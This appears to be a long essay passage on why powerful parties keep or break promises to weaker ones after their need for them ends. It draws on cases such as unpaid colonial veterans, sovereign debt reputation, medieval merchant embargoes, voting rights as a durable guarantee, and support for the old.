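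The United States did keep its larger promise to the Philippines. The 1934 law had set a ten-year timetable for independence, and Congress granted it on 4 July 1946, after the Japanese occupation delayed it. Congress had little reason to refuse. Moore describes it as eager to end its responsibility for the islands, and the next year the United States obtained a 99-year lease on its main bases there. Keeping this promise also gave Congress an argument for breaking its promise to the soldiers, because they were about to become citizens of another country.

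### West African soldiers and the French state

France had a similar dispute with its West African soldiers before the war was over. It still needed soldiers in the autumn of 1944, but it replaced many of the West Africans at the front with recruits from newly liberated France. Several hundred other West Africans, whom the Germans had captured in 1940, stopped on their way home at Thiaroye, a camp outside Dakar, and refused to travel on until the army gave them their back pay. On 1 December French forces opened fire on them. The army reported 35 deaths, but some historians believe there were many more. Some unpaid armies have succeeded by refusing to disband, but these men had almost no weapons.

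When the West African colonies became independent around 1960, France froze the pensions of veterans there while continuing to raise those of French veterans. Moore estimates that about 120,000 colonial veterans received lower pensions. Inflation widened the gap every year. But France kept paying, even though the pensioners had no power over it. Under the simple model, France would have stopped altogether. It may have wanted good relations with the new states, and a frozen pension cost it less each year in real terms.

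In 2001 France's highest administrative court ruled that lower pensions for foreign veterans were discriminatory, in a case brought by Amadou Diop, a former sergeant from Senegal. The government raised the pensions in stages and reached equal rates between 2007 and 2011. The veterans had little leverage, because France no longer needed their services and few of them could vote there. They won equal pensions through the court and the sympathy of the French public, though many had died before the money came.

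### Bad faith, conflicting promises and second thoughts

A government that breaks a wartime promise may never have intended to keep it, may have promised the same thing to several parties, or may have changed its mind once the task was done. In the Arab case, it is hard to prove that Britain never intended to keep its promise. Sir Gilbert Clayton, who drafted McMahon's letters, said in 1923 that Palestine was too sensitive for any definite pledge so early in the war. If so, McMahon's staff knowingly left open a question that Hussein wanted settled. That is closer to deliberate vagueness than to a lie, and the Sykes–Picot agreement did provide for an Arab state of some kind.

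The evidence better fits the explanation that Britain made conflicting promises. It wanted French cooperation as well as an Arab revolt, and in the Balfour Declaration of November 1917 it promised to support a Jewish national home in Palestine. After the war it could not give all its partners everything they expected, and Hussein was easier to disappoint than France because Britain now needed him less.

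The Filipino case looks most like a change of mind after victory, since officials were still confirming the benefits in September 1945. But most of the promises the soldiers heard came from generals and administrators, not from Congress, which controlled the money. A weaker party should find out who will have the power to pay when the promise comes due.

### What earlier payment could have changed

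Suppose a government owes an ally 100 for a campaign and pays it in ten equal instalments, one after each stage. The ally can stop fighting if an instalment doesn't arrive, so he never risks more than 10. The last instalment is still a one-task promise, and if both sides reason backwards from it, the earlier ones are in doubt too. Paying before each stage removes that problem for the ally, but then the government risks losing 10 if he takes the money and stays at home. Britain paid Hussein gold in roughly this way. Some of it came before the revolt, and he could have slowed or stopped his campaign if Britain had stopped supplying him.

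Britain could not hand over a state in advance because the Ottomans still held the land. It could have agreed on a map with both Hussein and France, which would have settled which areas French interests covered. But France might have refused, and Hussein might not have revolted for the land France was willing to leave him. Holding land was also not enough without the strength to defend it. Faisal governed Damascus for nearly two years before the French army took the city.

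Filipino soldiers would have been safer with equal pay during their service than with benefits due later, since Congress could hardly have taken back wages they had already spent. MacArthur ordered equal pay again in 1945, but Congress refused to fund it. In *Perfecto N. Varon v. United States Veterans Administration* (1992), the D.C. Circuit followed its earlier ruling that the limit on the soldiers' benefits was constitutional. Diop, by contrast, won in France because judges there could apply a European human rights treaty over a French statute.

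The life insurance that Congress left in place in 1946 came closest to a protected promise. Each soldier had a contract and paid premiums while serving, and the Supreme Court had held in 1934 that Congress could not cancel such contracts just to save money.

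## Reputation with third parties

The Filipino soldiers could go to court to protect their insurance contracts, but most weaker parties in these cases had no court to turn to. Third parties may still protect them, often without meaning to, by losing trust in someone who has broken his word and refusing to deal with him. This loss of trust is called a reputation spillover.

Suppose the old lender has shrunk in importance and is now worth only 4 a year to the ruler, or 36 in total. The ruler would still gain 100 by repudiating the debt, so the lender can't stop him alone. But the ruler also deals with other bankers and merchants, and those dealings are worth 20 a year to him, or 180 in total. If repudiation would destroy a share *s* of them, he pays as long as

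36 + 180 × *s* ≥ 100

The share must therefore be at least 64/180, or about 36 percent. If the old lender were worth nothing, the minimum would be about 56 percent.

### When losing every lender is not enough

Much of the theory concerns the narrower case in which the third parties are all lenders. *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* (Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer, 2009) traces this theory to a 1981 article by Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz. A country whose income rises and falls can borrow in bad years and repay in good ones. If it has no other way to smooth its income, and nobody will ever lend to it again after a default, it will repay its debts up to some limit.

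*Sovereign Debt* (Bulow and Rogoff 1989) disputes the assumption that the country has no other way to insure itself against bad years. Suppose the country owes 100, the most that lenders would ever let it owe, and repayment is due in a good year. Instead of paying, it deposits the 100 abroad as security for an insurance contract. The contract pays out in bad years whatever the lenders would have lent, and in good years the country pays in whatever it would have repaid. The country is as well insured as before, and at 5 percent interest it also earns 5 a year on the deposit. So it gains by defaulting even if every lender shuns it afterwards, and lenders who foresee this lend nothing. Bulow and Rogoff conclude that lending to small countries has to rest on direct sanctions. If the ruler's other dealings were all loans of this kind, he could replace them with his own savings, so the threat of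 losing them would not protect the old lender.

The argument holds only if the defaulter has a safe place for its deposit. Panizza and colleagues summarise the work of later economists who doubted that it would, since its old creditors might interfere with payments from the foreign bank, or the bank might cheat a customer who had cheated others. In Mark Wright's 2002 model, banks profit from lending jointly and shut out any bank that does business with a defaulter. Manuel Amador pointed out in 2003 that a government which expects to lose power will spend the money rather than save it, so it still needs lenders.

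Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe (1998) looked outside the credit market for the missing penalty for default. In their model, some governments are honest and always repay, while others repay only when it suits them, and nobody can tell the two apart in advance. The government also deals with a second group, such as workers, who have to trust it too. If it defaults, the workers infer that it is not honest. Although a deposit abroad can replace a loan, the government would still lose the workers' trust by defaulting, so it has a reason to pay its lenders.

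Cole and Kehoe call a reputation general if it carries over to a government's other relationships, and partial if it affects only one. A government with a partial reputation can lose its lenders' trust and keep everyone else's. Which kind it has depends on what its other partners believe. If its workers think it cheats only foreigners, they learn nothing about their own prospects from a default on foreign debt.

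### How lenders have judged borrowers

In *Reputation and International Cooperation*, the political scientist Michael Tomz examined three centuries of international lending. He argues that investors start out unsure what kind of borrower a government is, and that they treat first-time borrowers differently from those with a record. They revise their opinion mainly when a government surprises them, so paying through a slump earns more trust than paying in a boom. Gersovitz (2009), in *A Review of Michael Tomz's Reputation and International Cooperation*, summarises the historical argument that debtors wanted a good name in order to borrow again, and that military or trade sanctions did little to sustain lending. Bulow and Rogoff concluded nearly the opposite.

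Lenders in Grossman and Van Huyck's *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* also consider why a borrower defaulted. They distinguish an excusable default, which both sides had implicitly allowed for, from an unjustifiable repudiation, and only the repudiation damages the borrower's reputation. This fits the bankers who kept lending to Philip II after each time he stopped payments. A ruler who repudiates because he no longer needs the lender has no such excuse, so he should lose the most trust. He therefore has good reason to plead poverty instead, as Mississippi's governor did.

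Latin America in the nineteenth century broadly fits Tomz's account. Brazil had worked harder than its neighbours to honour its early debts, and it received the largest share of the loans when investors returned. Argentina got new loans only after it settled its old debts in the 1860s. But, as with the American states, a government that can pay is also a better risk, whatever its reputation.

The recent record is less favourable to the theory. A survey by Panizza and colleagues found limited support for the idea that governments pay because they fear exclusion from credit markets. After several of the crises that began with Russia's default in 1998, borrowers returned to the market faster than in earlier decades. The survey found more support for explanations based on the harm a default does at home, and the workers in Cole and Kehoe's model are a domestic group.

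None of this shows that distrust spreads far beyond lending, either. In a modern case from Argentina, it spread at least from one policy to another. From 2007 to 2012, the government published false inflation figures, which reduced what it owed on bonds linked to the official index. Morelli and Moretti (2022), in *Information Frictions, Reputation, and Sovereign Spreads*, found that the false figures significantly raised the extra interest investors demanded to hold Argentine debt.

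### The federal loan of 1842

Lenders can also distrust a government that has kept its word. The United States government paid off its entire debt in the 1830s. In the summer of 1842, after several states had defaulted, it sent Colonel William Robinson to Europe to raise a loan and pledged import duties to cover the interest and repayment. According to PBS, James de Rothschild told the American agents that they could not borrow "a dollar, not a dollar".

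Robinson's *Report of the Commissioner Sent to Europe to Negotiate a Loan, &c* describes what the London bankers told him. They said that they trusted the federal government themselves, but that the customers they sold bonds to could not tell federal bonds from state bonds, so any bank that took up the loan would be unable to resell it. Robinson found this hard to believe, since Hamburg, Holland and even Egypt could borrow at 3 to 3.5 percent. He attributed some of the bankers' reluctance to an unfinished treaty negotiation between Britain and the United States and a revenue bill still before Congress, and he waited.

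Britain and the United States concluded the treaty and Congress passed the bill, but the bankers still refused. They now proposed that the federal government could borrow 60 or even 100 million at 3 percent if it accepted half or two-thirds of the sum in the bonds of certain states, which meant taking over those states' debts. On 3 October the London firm of Overend, Gurney put a version of this in writing. It suggested that the federal government issue 3 percent stock to buy out the bonds of Mississippi, Michigan, Arkansas, Illinois and Indiana, and pointed out that Parliament had just lent its credit to Canada in a similar way.

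Robinson concluded that the bankers had never doubted the federal government's good faith and were withholding the loan to make it assume the state debts. He went home without formally offering the loan to anyone, to spare his country a refusal.

His own report leaves room for a milder reading. He later writes that most European investors really did not understand the difference between the two kinds of bond, and that the proposal did not prove a conspiracy. Families with small incomes had put everything they had into American securities, and the bankers who had recommended them wanted to see them paid. The bankers could have had both motives, because the public's confusion gave them something to bargain with. Such confusion has persisted since the 1840s. According to *Categories, Creditworthiness, and Contagion*, professional investors still judge a government partly by what they think of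 countries they class with it, for instance by region or credit rating.

On either reading, much of the penalty fell on the federal government, which could not get its loan, even though it was Mississippi that had repudiated its bonds. When several borrowers share a reputation, each bears only part of the damage it does, so the threat of that damage deters each of them less. The bankers did not get what they wanted either. Congress never took over the state debts, and Mississippi had still not paid when the Treasury sold a $23 million loan under an act of January 1847 to pay for the war with Mexico (*The Loan of 1847*).

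### Why merchants needed guilds

If Robinson was right about the bankers' motive, they were running a boycott, and a boycott gives each member a reason to break it. In 1994, Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast studied this problem among medieval merchants, and Greif develops the argument in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a chapter of a later book. A town invites foreign merchants to tax their trade. Once they arrive, it can save money by leaving some of them unprotected, or it can rob them.

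An invented example shows why a cheated merchant can do little by himself. Suppose *n* merchants bring a town trade worth *n*(200 − *n*)/100 a year. Trade peaks at 100 with 100 merchants. With 99 it would be 99.99, because the others would take over nearly all of the missing merchant's business. The town takes 10 percent in tolls and spends half of that on protection. Leaving one merchant unprotected saves it 0.05. If he never comes back, it loses 0.0005 a year, or 0.0045 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. Even if two friends stay away with him, the total loss is only about 0.04. So the town cheats him, although losing all hundred merchants would cost it 45.

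Suppose the merchants agree that all of them will stay away if the town cheats anyone. Once they have left, the first few to return are valuable to the town, so they can trust it to treat them well, and each merchant can see this. On these figures, 94 merchants could safely return, leaving trade only 0.36 percent below its peak. The boycott would then cost the town about 0.16 in total, less than the 0.25 it can save by cheating five merchants.

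Greif argues that merchants needed an organisation that could declare an embargo and punish members who ignored it. Guilds could do this because they often controlled trade in their home towns, so a merchant who ignored an embargo abroad could lose his privileges at home.

The history of Bruges supports him. After the town mistreated them, German merchants there moved their business to Aardenburg in 1280, together with most of the other foreigners. Bruges agreed to new terms two years later. It then respected the rights of the other foreign merchants, including the well-organised Italians and Spaniards, but went back to abusing the Germans, whose local office had no power over merchants outside the town. In 1284 Bremen refused to join an embargo against Norway, and the other German towns excluded its merchants from all their offices abroad. By 1307 the Germans could hold an embargo against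 Bruges without help from the other foreigners, and Bruges kept the agreements that followed. During another embargo in 1358, Bruges tried to win over Cologne with trading privileges. Cologne refused, and Bruges settled in 1360.

Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) dispute part of this in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*. They argue that guilds had to be able to limit their membership but did not need to police their members. The exclusion of Bremen is consistent with both views, since it punished a town by ending its membership.

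### How a promise-breaker limits the damage

The ruler loses 36 percent of his other dealings after a breach only if enough of his other partners learn of it, believe that he could do the same to them, and supply something he cannot easily replace. Suppose news of the breach reaches partners who account for 80 percent of the 180. Of these, 60 percent see themselves in the old lender's position and leave, and the ruler can't replace 75 percent of what they supplied. Multiplying the three shares gives a loss of 36 percent, which is just enough to make him keep his promise. If the news reaches only 70 percent, he loses 31.5 percent and repudiates.

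News of a broken promise may not be enough, because outsiders often can't tell who was at fault. Flemish wool buyers dealt with this in 1261 by appointing a man in each of five cities to judge complaints against English sellers. The whole alliance would boycott any seller who was found at fault and refused to make amends.

A promise-breaker has more control over whether others identify with the victim. He can choose a victim already set apart by religion, race or legal status, or he can create the distinction himself. Edward I drove the Jews out of England in 1290, and the Riccardi kept lending to him as long as they had money. When Congress declared in 1946 that Filipino soldiers had not been in active service, it gave American veterans no reason to fear for their own benefits.

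The remaining partners can stay without being naive. Greif points out that when a ruler abuses some merchants, the future taxes of the rest become more valuable to him, so his promise to them becomes more reliable. People who expected a breach also learn little from it. In Cole and Kehoe's model, the workers lose trust because they had thought the government might be honest. Partners who already assume that a ruler keeps promises only to those he needs will learn nothing about his character when he repudiates his debt to a lender he has replaced, and will instead ask how long he is likely to need them.

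How much a ruler's reputation can protect his old lender depends partly on why he stopped needing the loans. If rival bankers have replaced the lender, the ruler now depends on them, so their opinion of him matters. If a silver mine has freed him from borrowing, he no longer needs any banker. Partners of another kind may still restrain him. James II had ample revenue, but he lost his throne after he turned on the Church and several of his Protestant officers deserted.

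The old lender is still worth 36 to the ruler, so the ruler's other dealings must be worth at least 64 for any loss of trust to make him pay. When they are worth less, he repudiates even if everyone hears of it and nobody ever deals with him again.

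## Turning temporary leverage into a durable guarantee

A weaker party that cannot rely on third parties may do better to act while the other side still needs or fears it. It can use this leverage to obtain a durable guarantee, an arrangement meant to protect it after the leverage is gone. The best-known theory of how this works comes from the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000). In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, they ask why the elites who ruled nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poorer people, who could then tax them.

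### A threat that comes and goes

In their model, the poor are too disorganised to revolt in most years, but now and then a slump or a lost war gives them a chance, and the elite has to offer them something. It could tax itself and hand over the money, but it would have a reason to keep paying only while the danger lasted, and the poor know this. If the elite instead gives them the vote, a poor majority can set taxes itself, even in years when it could not revolt.

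Let *t* be the largest amount that taxes can transfer to a poor person in a year, *r* what a revolt is worth to him, and *q* the chance that the poor can revolt in any given year. With *d* again as the discount factor, payments alone prevent a revolt if

*t* + *d* × *q* × *t* / (1 − *d*) ≥ *r*

The first term is this year's payment. The second is the present value of later payments, which the elite will make only in years of danger.

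Suppose *t* is 10, *r* is 55 and *d* is 0.9. The vote is worth 100 to a poor person, because it brings him 10 every year. If the poor can revolt in one year out of twenty, a promise of payments is worth only 14.5 to him, so the elite has to give him the vote to prevent a revolt. If they can revolt in three years out of five, which is above the tipping point of one year in two, the promise is worth 64, and the elite can keep its power by paying.

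The elite therefore gives the vote to people who are rarely dangerous and pays off those who are often dangerous, since people whose leverage keeps returning can believe in later payments without a guarantee. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century but became a democracy only in 1919. German men over 25 could vote after 1870, but the parliament they elected could not appoint ministers. Britain and France, where organised labour was weaker, extended the franchise earlier.

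*Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that Acemoglu and Robinson have since corrected the proposition that contains this condition. One difficulty with the original is that people who expect to get the vote the next time they can revolt may settle for money now, which lets the elite put off reform. In the example, this expectation is enough to prevent a revolt if the opportunity comes more often than about one year in eleven. The elite is sure to give the vote at once only if opportunities are rarer than that.

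### Fear of revolution and the spread of the vote

Earl Grey, the British prime minister, told Parliament in 1831 that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The Reform Act of 1832 followed years of riots and raised the electorate to 813,000, in a country of about 24 million people. In the 1850s, when there was less unrest, most of the House of Commons saw no need for further reform. After a slump and riots in London's Hyde Park, Parliament passed another Reform Act in 1867, and the electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Some historians credit party rivalry instead, since the Conservatives who passed the 1867 Act may have hoped that the new voters would support them. Acemoglu and Robinson answer that the Act increased the electorate far more in the towns, where the Conservatives were weak, and that the party lost the next election.

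In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) tested the link between fear of revolution and voting reform in up to 21 European countries between 1820 and 1938. Nobody can observe the threat of revolution directly, so they used revolutions in other countries as a proxy, since these could inspire local rebels and alarm local rulers. Each additional revolution abroad was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75 percent higher odds of a reform. The result held when they controlled for income, education, war and other likely causes. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports a similar link in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007.

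This is good evidence that fear led to reform, but it does not show why rulers offered votes rather than money. Aidt and Jensen leave payments out of their version of the model. To test the theory's explanation for that choice, we need to know how often people had threatened their rulers before the reform.

*Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) reports such evidence from Russia. In 1864 Tsar Alexander II created elected local assemblies that could tax and spend, and his officials fixed the peasants' share of the seats in each of 365 districts. If the theory is right, peasants who had rebelled often should have received fewer seats, and they did. In the main estimate, the peasants' share falls from 48.3 to 38.5 percent between a fairly quiet district and a fairly turbulent one. A simple comparison gives a fall of only about one percentage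 point, but records of unrest are incomplete, so the main estimate infers unrest from how common serfdom had been.

A simpler explanation is that officials gave few seats to peasants they feared. In Solikamsk, one of the most turbulent districts, they gave the landowning gentry more seats than there were nobles qualified to fill them. Dower and colleagues therefore ran a second test, using the number of rural schools built between 1860 and 1880. If the assemblies were a substitute for the threat of revolt, unrest should have done more to bring peasants schools in districts without assemblies. Instead, the link between unrest and new schools was more negative in those districts. This contradicts the theory's central mechanism, although the first result fits the theory. The case is also a weak test of a real transfer of power, because peasants held a majority of the seats in only eight districts.

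The widest survey, Treisman's *Democracy by mistake* (2020), is less favourable still. It examined 270 moves towards democracy between 1800 and 2015. Popular unrest preceded at least three-quarters of them, but only about 5 percent probably fitted the whole theory, in which an elite shares power to make its promise of redistribution believable. South Africa in 1994 was the best fit. In about three-quarters of the cases, rulers lost control partly through their own mistakes, such as calling a vote they expected to win. These ratings depend heavily on Treisman's reading of the history, although a second reader largely agreed with him on a sample of 14 cases. Acemoglu and Robinson have probably explained why people with brief leverage should want more than a promise, but not how most countries became democracies.

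How much money the vote brings is also uncertain. British taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927, but that period included a world war as well as two large reforms of the franchise. Aidt found in *Democratization and the Size of Government* that governments in Western Europe spent more per head where more people could vote, but the link between voting rights and revenue was less clear and may not be causal. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues conclude that democracy does not uniformly reduce after-tax inequality.

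### Why the vote might not last

If an elite gave people the vote only because it feared them, it has a reason to take the vote back once the fear has passed. Acemoglu and Robinson rule this out in their model by assuming that nobody can withdraw the vote. They argue that excluding people again is difficult once political parties have formed. Yet in their own account of France, universal male suffrage followed the revolution of 1848, and new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850. In a later article, *Theory of Political Transitions*, they point to many military coups in Latin America that specifically aimed to reduce redistribution.

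An elite may be able to keep power without abolishing the vote. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) distinguish legal power, such as the right to vote, from the actual power that comes from wealth, weapons and organisation. When citizens gain legal power, the elite can respond by spending more on bribes, political parties or private armed groups. The elite has an advantage because it has few members, each with a lot at stake.

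Suppose a thousand labourers each produce goods worth 100 a year, and ten landowners can use their power to hold wages down to 60. Each labourer loses 40 a year, while each landowner gains 4,000. A landowner might sensibly spend 1,000 a year to keep this power, but no labourer would spend more than 40 a year to end it. Each labourer also has reason to hope that the others will do the work.

Under some conditions in the model, the elite's extra spending fully offsets the effect of the vote, so the laws favour the elite as often as before. Slightly improving the citizens' legal position can even harm them, because it gives the elite more reason to fight for control. Democracy can become permanent only when the citizens' legal advantage is large enough.

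### Black voters in the American South

The main historical example in the 2008 article is the American South after the Civil War. Former slaves gained the vote, but the South kept its large plantations and low-paid labour, partly because white landowners and their allies restricted Black workers' movement and used intimidation and lynching against them.

Black men's right to vote had seemed secure. During Reconstruction, when the federal government remade the defeated Southern states, the Republican Party needed Black votes to compete in the South. Congress gave Black men the vote in most of the former Confederacy in 1867, and in 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment prohibited the states from denying anyone the vote because of race. American law has no stronger form of promise than a constitutional amendment. White Democrats attacked and cheated Black voters, and federal protection weakened in the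 1870s, but many Black men were still voting in the 1880s.

The political scientist Richard Valelly emphasises the changing needs of the Republicans. In 1890, when national elections were still close, House Republicans passed a bill for federal supervision of elections. It failed in the Senate, where some Republicans cared more about other legislation. Then the party gained a large lead in the North and West. It won every presidential election from 1896 to 1908 without carrying any former Confederate state. It controlled both houses of Congress for most of that time but did not restore the election laws that the Democrats had repealed in 1894.

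Southern states could now take the vote away, and they did so without mentioning race. Mississippi's constitution of 1890, which also prohibited the state from redeeming its repudiated bonds, required voters to pay a tax and pass a test of reading or understanding. Louisiana adopted similar rules in 1898, and the number of registered Black voters there fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900. In 1903 the Supreme Court told Jackson Giles, a Black man from Alabama, to seek relief from the state or from Congress, much as it had told the Kiowa a few months earlier.

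Racism is a better explanation for white Southerners' attacks on Black voting than for why Republicans in Congress defended it for over twenty years and then stopped. The party's declining need for Southern votes fits that change, although the failure of the 1890 bill shows that its commitment was already weak while the votes were still useful. Black voters also had little actual power of their own. Most freed people never received land, so they depended for work on people who wanted to stop them from voting. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that reforming several institutions at once may succeed where changing one fails. Giving freed people land as well as votes would have been such a reform.

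The amendment remained in the Constitution, and Congress finally enforced it with the Voting Rights Act of 1965. By then millions of Black Americans had moved to northern and western states where they could vote, and politicians there needed their support. As with the Muscogee treaties, the old text helped once someone had the power and a reason to enforce it.

### Who enforces the guarantee later?

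In June 1215 rebel barons forced King John of England to accept Magna Carta, a charter that limited his powers. They did not trust him, so one clause allowed a committee of 25 barons to seize his castles and lands if he broke the charter. The clause could work only while the barons were armed and united against him. Pope Innocent III annulled the charter within ten weeks, at John's request, and the two sides went to war.

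John's son, Henry III, reissued the charter in 1225 without that clause, in return for a tax. This exchange lasted longer than the committee because kings kept needing taxes, and their subjects could ask them to confirm the charter each time. The barons also had their own soldiers. Koyama argues that medieval lords could hold a king to his promises because armed force was spread among them. Roger Bigod, Earl of Norfolk, who had a retinue of 31 knights and men-at-arms, was one of the lords who made Edward I confirm the charter in 1297. The Jewish lenders whom Edward had expelled seven years earlier had no such force.

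An army loses its leverage when it disbands. In 1647 the English Parliament had defeated Charles I and wanted to dismiss much of the New Model Army, its main force. Parliament owed the infantry about 18 weeks' pay and the cavalry about 43, and at first offered them six weeks' pay. The soldiers refused to disband, seized the king and later occupied London. But they eventually received much of their back pay as certificates they could exchange for confiscated Crown land. Many soldiers needed cash and sold their certificates cheaply to officers. When the monarchy returned in 1660, the Crown took the land back, and the army soon disbanded.

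The officers of the Continental Army, which fought for American independence, faced the same problem in 1783. Congress had promised them half pay for life, but peace was near and many doubted they would ever be paid. An anonymous letter in their camp at Newburgh, New York, urged them not to disband until Congress met their demands. George Washington talked them out of it. Congress then offered them five years' full pay instead, in certificates that earned interest.

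Congress had no power to tax, so the certificates lost most of their value, and many officers sold them to speculators. In 1790 a new federal government, which could tax, exchanged the certificates for its own bonds, regardless of who had first earned them. The speculators had used their money and political influence to press for payment, which scattered veterans could not do. Selling a claim may put it in the hands of people with the power to enforce it, but the original holder does not share in what they collect.

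Parliament protected itself differently after it replaced James II with William III in 1689. It had given Charles II and James revenues for life, but in 1690 it granted William the excise for life and the customs for only four years. One member warned in the debate that princes who had not needed money had not needed Parliament. Parliament also authorised army discipline for only about a year at a time. William's war with France cost more than twice what the ordinary taxes brought in, so he had to keep asking for more, and Parliament has met every year since 1689.

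The war was much of the reason the king needed Parliament, and Parliament could not have counted on the war lasting. But the borrowing that paid for it gave investors something to lose too. They had more faith in debts that Parliament had authorised, so a king who dismissed Parliament would have put his loans at risk as well as his taxes.

A weaker party with only a short time to bargain should therefore ask who will be able to punish a breach once its leverage is gone. The vote can give people renewed power at every election, if they can defend their right to use it. Allies can help when a breach would hurt them too, as it would have hurt the holders of government debt, but Black Southerners found that a party's support could end when it no longer needed their votes. Parliament had the strongest position because the king needed it again every year. An army cannot make itself needed every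 year in peacetime, so it does best to collect its pay before it goes home.

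## Why societies support members who no longer contribute

Most people who live long enough end up with very little leverage, because someone too frail to work has no labour to withhold and can rarely hurt anyone. If stronger parties kept promises only while they needed the weaker ones, frail old people would get nothing, and people disabled from birth would never have been promised anything. Yet rich countries spend about 8 percent of their national income on public pensions, and millions of families look after relatives who will never repay them. This is the strongest evidence in the field against the idea that promises lapse when the need ends.

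### Hume's powerless creatures

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagines creatures living among us who can reason but are too weak to resist us, or ever to "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks humanity would require us to treat them gently, but only our kindness would restrain us, because we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing that we wanted for ourselves. In his view, rules of justice exist because they are useful to the people who keep them, and here they would be useless to us.

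Hume thinks animals are plainly in this position. He adds that Europeans imagined themselves as far above Native Americans as above animals, and abandoned both justice and humanity in dealing with them. He also says that men in many countries keep women in something like slavery, but he believes women can usually win a share of men's rights through charm and persuasion, so leverage need not be force. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that the imaginary creatures can obey and resent their position, but neither take part in the conventions that create rights nor benefit from them.

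David Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher, applied similar reasoning to modern societies in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), deriving morality from the terms that self-interested people would accept for their mutual benefit. Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, quotes his view that the old are not the difficult case, because they "have paid for their benefits by earlier productive activity". The difficult case is people whose care will always cost more than they can produce, who Gauthier says are "not party to the moral relationships grounded by a contractarian theory".

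The old are also a difficult case. Their work is over, just as the Arab revolt was over when Britain decided the borders, and a purely selfish worker gains nothing by paying for that work now. Gauthier answers that people benefit from becoming the kind of person who keeps agreements, because others who keep theirs will then cooperate with them. Many philosophers doubt that this works, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*.

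Nussbaum argues that people have a claim to support because of the dignity of human need, whether or not anyone gains by supporting them. One of her examples is Sesha Kittay, a woman in her twenties with cerebral palsy and severe mental disabilities who will never walk, talk or read. Many disabled people contribute a great deal when society lets them, but Sesha's claim cannot depend on what she contributes. Nussbaum also argues that Sesha differs less from everyone else than it seems, since other people are independent only between childhood and old age.

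That is mainly an argument about what people owe each other. Nussbaum adds the factual claim that the growing inclusion of disabled people shows that people do pursue justice for its own sake. Testing this claim requires knowing how much of the support people give could come from self-interest.

### A chain between generations

The economist Paul Samuelson published the best-known model of support for the old in 1958. As Lee (2019) explains in *Samuelson's Contributions to Population Theory and Overlapping Generations in Economics*, people in the model work for two periods of their lives and are retired for the third. Nothing they produce lasts, so they cannot store food or build a house for retirement. Retired people can live only on gifts or on the repayment of loans they made to younger workers. But middle-aged workers want to lend more than young ones want to borrow, so lenders get back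 less than they lent. Everyone would be better off if each generation supported the one before it.

Hammond (1975), in *Charity*, gave an early explanation of why a selfish worker would support the old: each generation rewards or penalizes the one before it. Suppose Anna is old, Ben is working and Clara is still a child. Ben gives up 10 to support Anna, but the same support will be worth 40 to him thirty years later, when he has nothing else. Everyone follows one rule: support the old, except those who refused to support someone who deserved it. If Ben refuses to support Anna, Clara can refuse to support him without losing her own claim on the generation after hers. She also saves 10, so her threat is believable.

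Ben supports Anna only if he is patient enough. If he values a benefit next year at 0.96 of the same benefit today, receiving support in thirty years is worth 11.8 to him now, and he supports Anna. At 0.95, it is worth only 8.6, and he lets her starve.

Anna has no leverage at any point. Ben supports her because he will depend on Clara, who will judge him by what he did for Anna. Ben, the stronger party, still acts out of need, but he will need Clara rather than Anna.

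The chain works without a final generation to settle the account, and a known final generation would destroy it. If everyone knew that no one would come after Clara, she would get no support in old age and would have no reason to support Ben, who would then have no reason to support Anna. Without a known last generation, this reasoning can't start. An uncertain end does less harm, as it did for the ruler and his lender. If Ben values next year 0.96 times as much as this year, he supports Anna as long as he thinks the chain has less than about a 15 percent chance of breaking before he is old.

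The same arrangement can hold an organisation together. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, showed that people with finite careers will cooperate more if their organisation has no end, and that it can make sense to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. Messner and Polborn (2003), in *Cooperation in Stochastic OLG games*, describe the cooperation in Cremer's model as almost complete. It falls short because a member about to leave has nothing more to gain by working. The others can allow for this by agreeing to an easy last stretch and punishing only those who stop early. Dickson and Shepsle, in *Working and Shirking*, found stable patterns of this kind. In one, members contribute until a set age. In another, they contribute only in the middle of their lives, which resembles childhood, work and retirement.

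The model does not explain how a chain begins. If nobody expects support, nobody has a reason to give it, and that outcome is just as stable as the chain. Someone also has to support the first old people, who may have supported no one. Ida May Fuller, the first American to receive a monthly Social Security pension, had paid $24.75 in taxes and collected nearly $23,000 before she died at 100. The chain also does not protect someone who was never able to support anybody, unless the rule excuses him.

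### Insurance, votes, affection and norms

Insurance against bad luck gives people a more direct reason to help. A miner who may break his back next year has reason to support a fund for miners who broke theirs this year. This motive explains sick pay and disability benefits fairly well, but it disappears once a person knows he no longer faces the risk. A man who has just retired in good health gains nothing for himself from a fund for injured workers.

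Old people can also vote to protect their pensions, but they are a minority. In *Social Security Survival*, the economist James Buchanan asks why young Americans also support the system when they might earn considerably more from private schemes. They may do so partly because public pensions spare them the cost of supporting their own parents.

Governments that have little to fear from voters pay pensions too. Germany introduced them in 1889, long before it became a democracy. In 2004 the economists Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990 and found that democracies did not spend significantly more on pensions than other countries with similar incomes and age structures. Votes may still protect existing pensions, but they are not the main reason pensions grew. Some economists suggest that governments pay the old to give up jobs that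 younger people would do better. If so, older workers have some leverage, but only until they retire.

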